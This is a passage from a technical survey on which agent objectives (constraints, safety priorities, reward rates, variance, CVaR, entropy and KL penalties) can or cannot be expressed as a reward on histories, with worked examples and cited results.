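so t adds the same amount to whatever follows it. Their general axiom, temporal γ-indifference, uses unequal weights in place of the halves. It requires t to multiply the difference in value between A and B by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. Together with the other four axioms, this is necessary and sufficient for a Markov reward with a discount that may vary from one transition to another. If γ may exceed 1, the axiom amounts to memorylessness.

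The paper by Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also includes an even stronger axiom, path-obliviousness, which applies when only the final state matters, as in chess but not in figure skating. Under this axiom, the utility of a history is the value of its last state minus the value of its first.

The two-room task violates memorylessness because the better button in room 2 depends on the first press. Adding the remembered bit to the state splits room 2 into two states. The axiom applies only to pasts that lead to the same state, so it no longer relates the two cases. If the state contains the whole history, every state has only one past and the axiom imposes no constraint. The telescoping reward then turns u into a reward at each step without any axiom about time.

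State augmentation does not change whether an objective satisfies the independence axiom. It gives each history a longer description but does not change its probability, so the distributions A, B and C and their mixtures stay the same. If a designer prefers A to B but reverses that preference once both are mixed with C, giving the agent more memory does not remove the reversal.

Subramani and colleagues conclude in an appendix that, in an environment with finitely many histories, any ordering of trajectory distributions that no function on histories can produce must violate independence or continuity. This result applies to policies only if the designer judges a policy solely by the trajectory distribution it produces. Under that assumption, they doubt that objectives more general than functions on histories offer much benefit if preferences ought to satisfy both axioms. Whether preferences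 ought to satisfy both is disputed, especially where fairness is concerned.

### Three tests for an objective

Checking independence directly means considering every A, B, C and p, but three of its consequences are easier to check. If an objective fails any of them, no reward on histories reproduces its ordering. An objective that passes all three may still violate independence.

The equal-options test requires a mixture of two equally good options to be as good as either one. This follows from the independence axiom, because mixing both sides of A ~ B with B gives pA + (1 − p)B ~ B. The covariance between the presses in the two rooms fails the test, because "always LL" and "always RR" both score zero but choosing between them by a fair coin toss does not.

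The deterministic-policy test requires that, in every environment, some best policy chooses a single action with certainty after each history. An agent with a randomised policy could make all its random choices before the run starts, one for each history it might reach, so the policy is a mixture of deterministic ones. As noted earlier, at least one of these deterministic policies has an expected return at least as high as the mixture's. An objective fails the test if there is even one environment in which every best policy has to randomise.

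The shift test moves a small probability ε from a history h to a history h′. If C is the rest of the distribution, the move replaces (1 − ε)C + εh with (1 − ε)C + εh′. By independence, this is an improvement exactly when h′ ≻ h, whatever C is. If the objective's numerical values matter, and not only its ordering, the change in value must also equal ε[u(h′) − u(h)] from every starting distribution. A stricter test for orderings requires that if one shift exactly offsets another at one starting distribution, it does so at every other starting distribution where both are possible. This is why the lines in the triangle are parallel.

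The table applies the tests to four objectives. It also includes continuity, because none of the three tests examines it.

| Objective | Equal options | Deterministic policy | Shifts | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed with probability at least ½ | Passes | Passes | Fails | Holds |
| Maximise one average subject to a limit on another | Passes with one limit | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Put safety strictly before reward | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
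| Maximise E[R]/E[T] | Passes | Passes | Fails | Holds |

### A success rate of at least one half

As the previous section showed, no reward on histories can reproduce the threshold objective of Subramani and colleagues. Under this objective, a policy is satisfactory if it succeeds at least half the time, and a higher success rate does not make it better.

The first two tests do not detect the problem. A mixture of two satisfactory policies is satisfactory, and a mixture of two unsatisfactory ones is unsatisfactory, so mixing equally good policies gives a policy that is just as good. The deterministic policy "always succeed" is also at least as good as any other policy.

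The shift test shows that this objective violates independence. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from failure to success makes an unsatisfactory policy satisfactory if its probability of success was 45%, but makes no difference if it was 70%. Certain success is better than certain failure, but mixing each evenly with certain success gives success probabilities of 100% and 50%, which are equally good under this objective. Mixing has turned a strict preference into indifference, which the axiom rules out.

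Independence is the only axiom that fails. Continuity holds even though the objective jumps at one half. It takes only two values, so whenever A ≽ B ≽ C, B is as good as A or as good as C, and setting p to 1 or 0 gives the required mixture.

Subramani and colleagues note that their impossibility results extend to policies with memory, because a reward that ranked all policies correctly would also rank the memoryless ones correctly.

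The same threshold causes no difficulty when it applies within a run. If each run is one day and the objective is for at least half of that day's deliveries to be on time, the day's history is enough to check it, so an agent that counts its deliveries can receive a reward for it at the end of the day. One day's history is not enough to check whether at least half of all days are good days.

### Limits on averages

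In a constrained problem, the agent maximises the expected total of one reward while keeping the expected total of another above some limit. For example, a taxi company might want to maximise average income while keeping average energy use within a limit. Any policy that meets the limit ranks above any that does not.

Bowling and colleagues show that such objectives can violate independence, using an environment in which two presses, each L or R, produce four possible histories. The payoffs below are one set that produces the reversal they describe. The expected second reward must be at least 0.

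| History | Base reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 4 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | 0 |
| RL | 1 | 0 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

Let A be an even mixture of RL and RR, and let B be LL with certainty. A meets the limit, with an expected second reward of 0.5, and B does not, so A ≻ B. When each is mixed evenly with RR, the mixture with A has an expected base reward of 0.25. The mixture with B has an expected second reward of exactly 0, so it meets the limit, and its expected base reward is 2. The preference reverses because RR exceeds the limit by enough to offset LL's shortfall.

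The same environment fails the deterministic-policy test. The best policy produces LL and RR with probability one half each and earns 2 on average, while the best deterministic policy that meets the limit always produces RL and earns 1.

Replacing the limit with a penalty cannot make the agent prefer the required mixture to both LL and RR. If the agent's reward is the base reward plus λ times the second reward, LL is worth 4 − λ and RR is worth λ. When λ is below 2, the agent always chooses LL and breaks the limit. When λ is above 2, it always chooses RR and earns no base reward. At λ = 2, both histories are worth 2, so the required mixture is optimal, but so is always choosing LL.

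Continuity also fails, because no mixture of RL and LL is exactly as good as LR. RL is better than LR, and both meet the limit exactly, while LL violates it. Mixing any amount of LL into RL therefore breaks the limit and makes the result worse than LR.

An objective with a single limit passes the equal-options test, provided that all policies that break the limit count as equally bad. An objective with two limits can fail it, because one policy may break the first limit and have slack in the second, while another does the opposite, and an even mixture of the two may satisfy both.

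Under a constrained objective, the right action after a given history can depend on what would have happened if that history had not occurred. Suppose that after some history the agent can choose either a base reward of 4 with a second reward of −1, or a base reward of 1 with a second reward of 0. If that history is certain to occur, only the second choice meets the limit. But if it occurs half the time, and the agent otherwise collects a base reward of 0 and a second reward of 1, the first choice also meets the limit on average and earns more.

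This violates a principle that Bowling and colleagues call sequential consistency. Under this principle, if one continuation is better than another when the history before it is certain, it must also be better when that history is only one possibility. They show that independence implies sequential consistency, which they consider much harder to reject than independence itself. They compare violations to a familiar inconsistency in human choice, in which someone prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but takes the $100 on day 100.

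### Strict priorities

A designer may want safety to come first, so that no amount of extra reward justifies any increase in the probability of a disaster. Reward then matters only when choosing between equally safe policies. This ordering is called lexicographic because it ranks policies the way a dictionary orders words, using the next criterion only to break ties.

Such an ordering satisfies independence. Each history has a pair of numbers, one for safety and one for reward. Mixing two distributions with the same C multiplies the difference in each expected number by p, so the first criterion on which they differ still ranks them the same way. The ordering therefore passes all three tests.

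An objective that puts avoiding disaster before everything else breaks continuity, as *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows. Suppose A and B are safe, A is better than B, and C is a disaster. Continuity requires some mixture of A and C to be exactly as good as B. But a mixture with any chance of C, however small, is worse than B, and a mixture with no chance of C is just A, which is better than B.

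No real-valued function, expected value or otherwise, can represent this kind of ordering. Subramani and colleagues prove this with an agent that takes the preferred action with probability x in one state and probability y in a second. Policies are ranked by x, with y breaking ties. Suppose a function J ranked them correctly. For each x, J would be larger at y = 1 than at y = 0, so these two values would bound an interval. The intervals for different x could not overlap, because every policy with a higher x must score above every policy with a lower one. Each interval would therefore contain a rational number that no other interval contains, which is impossible because there are uncountably many values of x and only countably many rational numbers.

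Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that an ordering satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence exactly when some list of expected values represents it lexicographically. Shakerinava and colleagues show that a list of two is enough when there is one kind of disaster and continuity holds among the safe outcomes. A safe history gets the pair (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility, and a disaster gets (−1, 0). The expected first number is then the probability of safety minus 1. The second number is 0 for any run that ends in disaster, so rewards the agent collected before the disaster don't count.

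In one example, an agent has four moves, and certain states carry a 10% risk of disaster each time it leaves them. From one starting state, it should go left and give up a high reward on the right, because the left side is safer. From another, both directions are equally safe, so it should go right for the reward. The agent needs to consider both reward and risk to choose correctly in the two cases.

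Under a condition that plays the role of discounting, Shakerinava and colleagues prove that the agent always has a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and is best from every starting state. Constrained problems may have no such policy. They also cite Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2024), who show that a slightly weaker form of independence guarantees a single policy that is best from every starting state when the environment is tree-shaped, so an objective can have such a policy without satisfying the full axiom.

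In a known environment with finitely many histories, a single reward can still produce the right best policy. There are only finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a minimum gap between any two unequal disaster probabilities. If that gap is at least 0.001 and expected rewards never differ by more than 10, a disaster penalty above 10/0.001 = 10,000 outweighs any possible gain in reward. But randomised policies can differ in risk by less than 0.001, so this penalty does not rank all policies correctly, and another environment may need a larger one. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a simple scalar reward may be enough for a specific task in a fixed environment. They add that strict priorities suit only goals that cannot be traded against each other, which may be uncommon in practice.

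### Reward per unit of time

The objective for an agent that repeats a task many times may be its rate of reward, which is the total reward divided by the total time. Over many runs, this rate approaches E[R]/E[T], where R and T are the reward and duration of a single run.

This ratio passes the equal-options test. If two policies have the same ratio k, each has an expected reward of k times its expected time, and so does any mixture of them. More generally, the ratio of a mixture lies between the ratios of its parts, so some deterministic policy is always best.

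Independence still fails. Suppose job A pays 1 and takes one minute, job B pays 3 and takes four minutes, and C pays nothing and takes one minute.

| Option | Expected reward | Expected time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Half A, half C | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Half B, half C | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.6 |

A is better than B, but an even mix of A and C is worse than an even mix of B and C. When half the runs are wasted minutes, an agent that does job A in the other runs wastes half its time, while one that does job B wastes only a fifth, because job B takes longer. The value of moving probability from A to B depends on what happens in the other runs, so the objective fails the shift test. In a triangle with A, B and C at the corners, the indifference lines are straight but not parallel, and they would all meet at one point outside the triangle if extended.

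Taking the ratio within each run avoids the problem. E[R/T] is the average of each run's rate, so it is linear, and an agent that tracks its reward and time can receive R/T at the end of the run. Under this objective, A has a value of 1 and B has a value of 0.75, and mixing each evenly with C halves both values. But this is a different objective, since it gives a one-minute run as much weight as a four-minute run.

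A designer who knows the environment can recover the best policy for the original ratio. If k is the highest ratio any policy achieves, then E[R] − kE[T] is 0 for the policies that achieve it and negative for all others, so a reward of R − kT makes exactly those policies optimal. When the agent can freely choose among A, B and C, k is 1, and the options are worth 0, −1 and −1. This reward correctly ranks A first, but it ties B and C, whose ratios are 0.75 and 0. When half the runs are unavoidably wasted, k is 0.6, and the reward has to change to R − 0.6T for the agent to choose B.

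## Variance and other measures of risk

Two policies with the same expected return can differ in how much their runs vary, and a designer may prefer the steadier one. The usual measure is variance, the expected squared distance between the return and its mean:

Var(G) = E[G²] − (E[G])².

Like the ratio of expected reward to expected time, variance combines two averages in a non-linear way. The first term is linear, because G² is a number attached to each history. The second term squares an average, so it is an outer function. If two policies have means m₁ and m₂ and variances V₁ and V₂, following the first with probability p and the second otherwise gives a variance of

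pV₁ + (1 − p)V₂ + p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₂)².

A linear objective would have only the first two terms. The third is the extra variation from not knowing which policy the initial draw will select.

A policy whose return is always 0 and a policy whose return is always 2 both have a variance of 0, but an even mixture of them has a variance of 1. Variance therefore fails the equal-options test, and no amount of memory can recover its ordering of policies.

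Few designers would minimise variance alone, since an agent that always earns nothing has zero variance. A more common objective is the mean minus some multiple of the variance. If the multiple is one half, a certain return of 0.5 scores 0.5, and so does an even chance of 0 or 2, which has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. If we mix each option equally with a certain return of 0, the first mixture has a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.0625, so it scores 0.21875. The second has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.75, so it scores 0.125. Mixing both options with the same alternative has broken the tie, which violates independence. Multiplying every return in the example by 1/(2λ) gives the same violation for any positive multiple λ.

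The difficulty disappears among policies that share a mean m, because their variance is E[G²] − m², which is linear. In *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, Xia (2017) minimises variance with the mean fixed at a chosen constant, and shows that this problem is equivalent to an ordinary decision process with a new reward function and a new discounted criterion.

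Computing the variance of a given policy is also easy. If the next reward R and the return after it Z are independent given the next state, then, conditional on that state, E[(R + Z)²] = E[R²] + 2E[R]E[Z] + E[Z²]. A planner working backwards from the end of the run therefore needs only the mean and mean square of the return at each state. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that researchers have known this since the 1980s. The variance also equals half the expected squared difference between the returns of two independent runs, but that squared difference is a score for a pair of histories rather than a single history.

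### An agent that refuses a payment

In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the penalty on variance is large enough, the agent should choose the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. An agent that can't remember the first reward can't do this. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to their axiom about time, temporal γ-indifference, and say that augmenting the state overcomes it.

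To test this, suppose nature's two payments are equally likely and the objective is the mean minus 3 times the variance. The last column of the table gives the expected value of a fixed utility, g − 3(g − 1)², where g is the total payment. An agent that remembers the running total can receive this utility as a reward.

| Agent's rule | Total if nature pays 0 | Total if nature pays 1 | Mean − 3 × variance | Expected fixed utility |
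|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the opposite | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always take 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Always take 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.25 | −1 |
| Copy nature | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 |

The fixed utility picks the right policy and ranks the four deterministic policies correctly, so in that sense memory overcomes the problem. But the utility assigns 1 to a guaranteed total of 1 and −1 to a guaranteed total of 2, whereas the original objective assigns them 1 and 2. In an environment where the agent could choose between these totals, it would choose the smaller one. The utility works in the first environment because the designer wrote the best policy's mean, 1, into the formula.

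Once policies can randomise, no reward on histories recovers the ordering, even in the original environment. An agent that always takes 1 after nature gives 0, and takes 1 with probability b after nature gives 1, scores 1 − b + ¾b². This falls from 1 at b = 0 to ⅔ at b = ⅔, then rises to ¾ at b = 1. Under any reward on histories, the expected return is linear in b, so it cannot fall and then rise. An agent that starts at b = 1 and makes only small changes to b will also stay there, even though b = 0 scores higher, because every small reduction lowers its score.

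The objective therefore violates both independence and the axiom about time, and memory fixes only the second violation. Bowling and colleagues' remark is correct about the best policy in their example but not about the objective.

When the variance penalty is above 2, the best policy is "choose the opposite", even though "always take 1" never earns less and earns more half the time. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) warns that penalizing variance sometimes leads to counterintuitive policies and lacks some desirable properties of the coherent risk measures used in finance. One such property is that a policy that never earns less should never rank lower. Refusing the payment also makes sense only as part of a plan made in advance, because once nature's payment is known, taking the 1 adds no variance.

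*Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) distinguishes four classes of policy by whether they can use the history and whether they can randomise. With a variance penalty, using the history can help, as the refused payment shows, but randomising can't, because a mixture's variance is never below the average of its parts' variances. With a strict limit on variance, randomising can help. Suppose the agent chooses between a certain 0 and an even chance of 0 or 4, and the variance must not exceed 1. The gamble has a variance of 4, so a deterministic agent has to take the 0. An agent that gambles with probability 0.1 earns 0.2 on average, with a variance of 0.76.

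*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* proves that maximising the mean under a variance constraint is NP-hard in some cases and strongly NP-hard in others. An efficient algorithm for all such problems would therefore also solve many famous problems that have no known efficient algorithm. Maximising expected return in a finite decision process with a Markov reward does not have this difficulty.

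### Attitudes to risk that a reward can express

Many kinds of caution can be expressed with linear objectives. The square root of the total payment, used earlier, is one example. It is concave, meaning that each extra unit of payment adds less than the one before. Under any concave utility, a certain payment is at least as good as a gamble with the same mean. A convex utility, whose slope increases, makes the agent seek risk.

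The probability of exceeding a target is also linear, because it is the expected value of a function that is 1 if the return exceeds the target and 0 otherwise. So is the expected squared distance to a fixed target c, which equals

E[(G − c)²] = Var(G) + (E[G] − c)².

Variance uses the same squared distance, but its target is the policy's own mean, which changes with the policy. With a fixed target, the score of a history does not depend on which policy produced it.

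A third possibility is exponential utility, which researchers usually write as

(1/β) log E[exp(βG)].

A negative β makes the agent cautious, a positive β makes it seek risk, and as β approaches 0 the expression approaches the ordinary mean. The logarithm is an outer function, so the value is not linear, but the expectation inside it is linear and the logarithm preserves the ordering. Dividing by a negative β reverses the ordering, so in that case the designer gives a reward of −exp(βG) at the end of the run.

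When returns follow a normal distribution, this utility equals the mean plus β/2 times the variance. With β = −1, it is the mean minus half the variance. For other distributions this formula is only approximate, and the difference matters when policies are mixed.

| Option | Mean − ½ variance | Exponential utility, β = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Even chance of 0 or 2 | 0.5 | 0.566 |
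| Half certain 0.5, half certain 0 | 0.219 | 0.219 |
| Half the gamble, half certain 0 | 0.125 | 0.244 |

An agent with exponential utility prefers the gamble both before and after the mixing. A designer who wants a steady agent and can accept a slightly different trade-off can therefore use exponential utility, expressed as a reward on histories, instead of a variance penalty. It also never makes the agent refuse extra reward, since exp(−G) always falls as G rises.

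### Quantiles and the worst cases

A designer can fix a probability and ask what level the return reaches, instead of fixing a target and asking how often the return exceeds it. The τ-quantile is the lowest level such that the return is at or below it with probability at least τ. The 0.5-quantile is the median.

Quantiles are not linear, and their ordering violates independence. Let A be a certain return of 1, and let B return 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. A has a median of 1 and B has a median of 0, so A is better. Suppose each option is then mixed with a certain return of 10, with weight 0.6 on the original option. The mixture with A returns 1 with probability 0.6, so its median is 1. The mixture with B returns 0 with probability 0.36 and 10 otherwise, so its median is 10 and it is now the better option. The equal-options test would not reveal this violation, because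 a mixture of two distributions with the same median also has that median.

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst share τ of runs. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with τ = ½ in which CVaR violates independence. A guaranteed return of 0 has a CVaR of 0, while an even chance of −1 or 2 has a CVaR of −1, so the guaranteed 0 is better. When each is mixed equally with a guaranteed return of 2, the preference reverses. In the first mixture, the worse half of runs all return 0, so the CVaR is still 0. In the second, only a quarter of runs return −1, so the worse half is split equally between returns of −1 and 2, and the CVaR is 0.5.

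Whether a run that returns 2 counts towards CVaR depends on how many other runs do worse. The run's history alone doesn't determine its contribution, so no reward computed from that history can supply it.

CVaR and the variance penalty have a similar mathematical structure. Each is the highest value that a family of linear objectives can reach:

Mean − λ × variance = the maximum over c of E[G − λ(G − c)²]

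CVaR = the maximum over c of E[c − max(c − G, 0)/τ].

For each fixed c, the expression on the right is the expected value of a function on histories. The best c is the policy's mean in the first case and its τ-quantile in the second, so different policies need different values of c. If two policies have equal scores but need different values of c, their mixture scores lower than either because no single c is best for both.

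This structure also explains why the deterministic-policy test detects neither objective. A maximum of linear functions is never higher at a mixture of policies than at the best policy in the mixture, so some deterministic policy is always best. In a known environment, the designer can search over c for a utility whose best policy is also best for the risk measure. The utility in the refused-payment example, with c = 1, is a result of such a search.

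### Planning without a record of past rewards

Even when a reward on histories can express an attitude to risk, the agent may need memory to act on it. Marthe and colleagues determine which objectives a planner can optimise exactly without adding anything to the state, for runs with a fixed number of steps and no discounting.

The standard method is dynamic programming, which starts at the last step and works backwards. At each state, the planner chooses the action with the best continuation, then keeps that choice fixed while planning for earlier states. Marthe and colleagues study the version of this method that gives the planner the most information. After every action, the planner has the full probability distribution of the future return, not just its mean. Distributional reinforcement learning refers to learning methods that track this distribution.

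The method can go wrong in two ways. First, the best choice at one state may depend on what happens in other branches. Suppose an agent receives 2 half the time, and otherwise reaches a state where it chooses between a certain 0 and an even chance of −1 or 2. A planner that maximises CVaR at τ = ½ chooses the certain 0 when it considers that state alone. This gives the complete plan a CVaR of 0, whereas the gamble would have given it 0.5. To rule out such cases, the objective must satisfy a form of independence.

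Second, the best choice may depend on the rewards already received. Marthe and colleagues therefore require a translation property, under which adding the same amount to every return never reverses a preference. The square root lacks this property, so the agent in the earlier example should gamble only if its first step gave a reward of 4.

Together, the two properties leave very few objectives. Independence and continuity imply that the objective has the same ordering as the expected value of some utility f. Let φ(h) be the certain amount that is as good as an even chance of 0 or h. By the translation property, adding any amount x must preserve this tie, so

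f(x + φ(h)) = ½f(x) + ½f(x + h).

Marthe and colleagues differentiate this twice with respect to h and set h to 0, which gives f″(x) = 4φ″(0)f′(x). The ratio f″(x)/f′(x) is therefore the same at every x. Apart from constant functions, which make all policies equally good, only straight lines and exponentials have this property. So among objectives that vary continuously with the return distribution, the planner can optimise only the mean, exponential utility, and objectives with the same ordering as one of these. The theorem does not cover quantiles, which can jump as the return distribution changes, but they are ruled out because they fail independence.

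Exponential utility works because exp(β(w + x)) = exp(βw) exp(βx), where w is the total so far and x is the total still to come. The factor exp(βw) is positive and the same for every option, so it doesn't change which option is best. With discounting, this no longer works in the same way, because a discounted future payment has less effect on the exponent. Marthe and colleagues describe an earlier method that handles discounting by changing the utility at every step, which makes the best action depend on the time as well.

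Knowing the whole distribution of future returns does not let the planner optimise any more objectives exactly, since ordinary dynamic programming already handles the mean and exponential utility. Marthe and colleagues conclude that the practical benefits of distributional methods must come from something else, such as more stable learning. They add that including the accumulated reward in the state, as some methods do, does not contradict their theorem.

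### Carrying the accumulated reward

Ávila Pires and colleagues combine distributional planning with such a record, which they call stock. Without discounting, the stock is a starting number c₀ plus the total reward so far. With discounting, the planner adds each new reward to the stock and divides the result by γ, which keeps past and future rewards on the same scale. The objective applies to the distribution of c₀ plus the return. Bäuerle and Ott introduced the idea of tracking stock in 2011 to maximise CVaR.

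The starting stock can also specify the task. Suppose an agent receives 1 for each apple it collects and tries to finish with a stock as close to 0 as possible. It collects three apples if it starts with a stock of −3 and two if it starts with −2, so one policy covers both tasks. Ávila Pires and colleagues used this principle to train a neural network to play the video game Pong, and a single trained agent could obtain various specific scores on request.

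Their guarantees rest on three conditions. The first, indifference to mixtures, requires that if one policy is at least as good as another from every starting point, it is at least as good when the starting point is random. This is slightly weaker than independence, because mixing may turn a strict preference into a tie but may not reverse it. The second, indifference to γ, requires that multiplying all returns by the discount factor γ never reverses a preference. These two conditions suffice for runs of bounded length. If either fails, there is an environment in which a planner that knows the best achievable return distribution can still choose a bad action.

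The third condition, Lipschitz continuity, applies to endless discounted runs. It limits how much the objective can change when the return distribution changes slightly. For an expected utility, this means the utility function's slope is bounded. Every expected utility satisfies the first condition, so the table shows only the other two.

| Utility of stock plus return | Indifferent to γ | Bounded slope | Where the guarantee applies |
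|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the distance to 0 | Yes | Yes | Bounded runs and endless discounted runs |
| Minus the shortfall below 0 | Yes | Yes | Bounded runs and endless discounted runs |
| Minus the squared distance to 0 | Yes | No | Bounded runs |
| 1 if above 0, otherwise 0 | Yes | No | Bounded runs |
| 1 if above a fixed positive margin, otherwise 0 | No | No | Bounded runs without discounting |
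| −exp(−x) | No | No | Bounded runs without discounting |

The fourth row shows how planning can fail in an endless run. Suppose an agent can either wait, which gives no reward, or stop, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. The objective is the probability that the discounted return is above 0. Waiting one more step doesn't lower this probability if the agent stops later, because even a heavily discounted reward is positive. The planner therefore rates waiting as highly as stopping at every step, and it may choose a policy that waits forever and gets no reward. Ávila Pires and colleagues leave open whether Lipschitz continuity is strictly necessary, but this example shows that the first two conditions are not enough.

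Without discounting, adding stock to the state extends exact planning on bounded runs from the mean and exponential utility to every expected utility of the return. It does not make variance or CVaR linear. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that if an objective is not an expected utility, no reward on the enlarged state is equivalent to it in every environment. They can still find a policy with nearly the highest CVaR by optimising a shortfall utility and searching over the starting stock, which corresponds to −c in the formula above. In parallel work, Moghimi and Ku developed a related method for utilities that average the shortfall over several targets.

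The set of objectives a planner can optimise is slightly larger than the set rewards can express. One objective that Ávila Pires and colleagues consider gives a policy a score of 1 if its return is certain not to be negative, and 0 otherwise. A certain return of 0 scores higher than a certain return of −1, but after each is mixed equally with a certain return of −1, both score 0. This violates independence, so no reward on histories reproduces the ordering. But mixing never reverses a preference here, so the objective is indifferent to mixtures, and distributional planning with stock can optimise it on bounded runs without discounting. A reward of 1 for every run that ends with a non-negative total also leads to a best policy for this objective. However, that reward ranks a policy that fails once in a thousand runs above one that always fails, while the objective scores both 0.

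## Entropy and diversity of outcomes

A designer may want an agent's runs to differ from one another, for example so that it explores its environment or gives varied answers to the same question. The usual measure of this variety is Shannon entropy. For a trajectory distribution D, it is

H(D) = −Σ D(h) log D(h),

where the sum covers all histories with positive probability and the logarithm is natural. If one history is certain, the entropy is 0. If n histories are equally likely, it is log n.

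In the two-room task, "always LR" and "always RL" both have entropy 0, but an even mixture of them has entropy log 2 (about 0.69). Entropy therefore fails the equal-options test, and no reward on histories reproduces its ordering of policies. Other measures of variety, such as the probability that two runs produce different histories, fail in the same way.

The entropy of a mixture is never below the weighted average of its parts' entropies. If the parts have no history in common, it exceeds that average by the entropy of the initial draw between them, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). The variance of a mixture has a similar extra term, which lowers the objective when variance is penalised. With an entropy bonus, the extra entropy raises the objective, so the agent usually has to randomise.

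### A reward that changes with the policy

Entropy is also an expected value, since H(D) = E[−log D(h)]. However, −log D(h) cannot serve as the reward in state augmentation, because the designer must fix the reward before anyone chooses a policy. The quantity is larger for rarer histories, and how rare a history is depends on the policy. For the history LR, it is 0 under "always LR" and 0.69 under the even mixture.

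D(h) is the product of the environment's probabilities and the policy's probabilities, so −log D(h) is the sum of a term for each. The environment's term does not depend on the policy, so a designer who knows the environment can use it as an ordinary reward. Only the policy's term causes the trouble, because it changes with the policy.

The designer could try to get round this by working out the best policy first and then fixing −log D(h) at its values under that policy. Suppose the objective is

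J(D) = E[r(h)] + αH(D),

where r is an ordinary reward on histories and α is positive. Suppose also that the agent can produce any distribution over the histories. Let D\*(h) = exp(r(h)/α)/Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(h) = α log D\*(h) + α log Z, and substituting this into the objective gives

J(D) = α log Z − α Σ D(h) log[D(h)/D\*(h)].

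The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of D from D\*. It is 0 when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so D\* is the only optimal distribution.

The frozen reward is r(h) − α log D\*(h). Taking logarithms as before shows that this equals α log Z for every history, so all policies have the same expected return under it. The table gives an example with three outcomes and α = 1.

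| Outcome | Reward r | Probability under D\* | −log of that probability | Frozen reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.665 | 0.408 | 2.408 |
| B | 1 | 0.245 | 1.408 | 2.408 |
| C | 0 | 0.090 | 2.408 | 2.408 |

Under the original objective, D\* scores 2.41, choosing uniformly at random scores 2.10, "always A" scores 2 and "always C" scores 0. Under the frozen reward, all four score 2.41, even "always C".

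When the environment involves chance, the agent may be unable to produce D\*, and the frozen reward may differ between histories. But every policy has the same expected frozen reward. The marginal benefit of raising a history's probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so the best policy gives every reachable history some probability. The agent can therefore shift slightly towards or away from any other policy. If some policy had a higher or lower expected frozen reward than the best one, one of these small shifts would improve the original objective, which is impossible at the optimum.

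Freezing the reward at some other distribution can be worse. If A, B and C have probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, their frozen rewards are 2.22, 2.90 and 3.00. The reward is correctly lower for A, which is too common, than for B and C, which are too rare. But an agent that maximises this reward will always choose C, and that policy has the lowest possible score under the original objective. The frozen reward gives the right direction for a small change, but it doesn't limit how far the agent moves in that direction.

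### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

Developers who fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning often subtract a penalty when the model moves away from a reference policy, usually the model they started with. Here a run is one answer to a prompt. If D_ref is the reference policy's distribution over answers, the objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence of D from D_ref. This equals

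E[r(h) + β log D_ref(h)] + βH(D).

The first term is the expected value of a fixed reward on histories, because the reference policy stays the same during training. The second is an entropy bonus, so the objective is not linear. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two equally good answers half the time. A policy that always gives the first answer has a penalty of β log 2, and so does one that always gives the second, but a policy that gives each half the time has no penalty.

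The best distribution is now proportional to D_ref(h) exp(r(h)/β). If the reference probabilities of A, B and C are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and β = 1, the best probabilities are 0.34, 0.38 and 0.28. Freezing the penalty at this optimum gives all three outcomes a reward of 0.77, so maximizing the frozen reward doesn't single out the best distribution here either.

Milosevic, Kataoka and colleagues (2026), in *The Dually Flat Geometry of Planning as Inference*, give the corresponding result for policies that act over many steps. The best policy multiplies each action's reference probability by exp(A/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Here A is the action's advantage, roughly how much better the action is than the policy's average from that state. They call this the linear case because the reward term is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state, but the full objective,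 which includes the penalty, is not linear under mixtures.

Subramani and colleagues prove that regularised objectives can produce orderings that no function on histories can. They write a regularised objective as

E[Σ γᵗ(R(sₜ, aₜ) − αF[π(sₜ)])],

where π(sₜ) is the list of probabilities that the policy gives to the actions in state sₜ, and F is any function of that list. Their proof takes F to be Shannon entropy and α to be positive. Because of the minus sign, this objective penalises entropy, whereas exploration methods usually reward it. The agent makes one choice between two trajectories with equal returns. The two deterministic policies tie, and every policy that randomises between them ranks below both. Under a function on histories, all of these policies would tie. With the opposite sign, the randomised policies would rank above both deterministic ones, which is equally impossible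 for a function on histories.

Elsewhere in the same appendix, Subramani and colleagues prove that regularisation can't replace memory in a task like "press different buttons". They write the objective there with +αF, but the sign makes no difference because the proof allows any F. F depends on the action probabilities in one state at a time, so for deterministic policies its contributions add up across the two rooms as a Markov reward's do, which leads to the same contradiction as before. Memory and regularisation can therefore each express some orderings that the other cannot.

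In a deterministic environment without discounting, the expected sum of the action entropies along a run equals the entropy of histories, H(D). If the environment involves chance, H(D) also includes the environment's randomness.

### Entropy of the states an agent visits

In exploration, the states an agent reaches may matter, but not the order in which it reaches them. In such cases, designers use the entropy of the *visitation distribution*, which gives the expected share of time a policy spends in each state, with later steps usually discounted.

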